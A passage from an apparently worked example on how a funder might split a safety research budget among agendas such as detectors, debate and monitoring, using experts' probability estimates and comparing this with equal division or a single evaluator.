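By every expert's estimates, detectors and debate do at least as well as each of the last four pairs, so only the first two rows remain as options. The funder can therefore expand debate and leave training fixes at $10 million without deciding which expert to believe. Each expert's best pair is the same if the payoffs are additive.

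The experts still disagree about whether to expand detectors or monitoring, largely because they differ on how likely a sudden jump in AI abilities is. Expert 3 favours monitoring partly because she sees an 80% chance that no such jump will happen. If she lowered that to 50%, she too would narrowly prefer detectors and debate. The funder could ask outside forecasters how likely a jump is, or hold back the disputed $10 million until early results arrive. If Expert 1 turned out to work on detectors, leaving her out would not change which pairs survive.

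The case for debate is less secure than it looks, because if Expert 3 halved her 40% chance that checking stays easier, detectors and monitoring would become her first choice by a fraction of a point. Seed questions would not help test this estimate, since they test forecasts of endpoints rather than beliefs about future systems. The assumptions also need sharper definitions. The funder might have to name a panel now to rule in 2032 on whether the tests were realistic.

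In this example, dependence between agendas affects the forecast more than the choice of portfolio. By Expert 1's figures, detectors and debate give a 53% chance of at least one useful agenda. Treating the agendas as independent, and so multiplying the four separate chances of failure, would raise that to 63%.

### Comparison with simpler rules

Another option is to give each agenda $15 million. If every success probability is halfway between its two values, the chance of at least one useful agenda is 51%, 40% and 43% under the three experts' estimates. Expanding detectors and debate gives a higher chance for all three experts, by about three percentage points on average.

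That advantage over equal division depends heavily on the experts' estimates of what extra money would achieve, and researchers have hardly ever tested such estimates. If extra money didn't help debate at all, the average advantage would fall to less than half a point, and equal division would do better on Expert 3's figures.

Equal division needs no estimates, so nobody gains by exaggerating, but researchers can still get a larger share by splitting their work into more agendas. If the funder counted AI feedback and weak-to-strong training separately, she would give two shares to methods that Dung and Mai expect to fail under the same conditions.

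She could also let an experienced evaluator decide. An evaluator can consider what the exercise leaves out, such as the quality of a particular team, and can decide in days. But an evaluator who backed the agendas most likely to reach their endpoints would expand monitoring and training fixes, which does worse than equal division on the first two experts' estimates and about the same on the third's. A better evaluator might choose debate because it doesn't depend on realistic tests. The funder could tell the two evaluators apart only if they wrote down their reasons and probabilities.

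Paying ten experts $150 an hour for two days would cost $24,000, or 0.04% of the budget, plus the time of the people who prepare the questions. A funder could run the exercise alongside her usual process and move money only where the experts' separate results agree. She would also have dated forecasts to score at the end of 2029.
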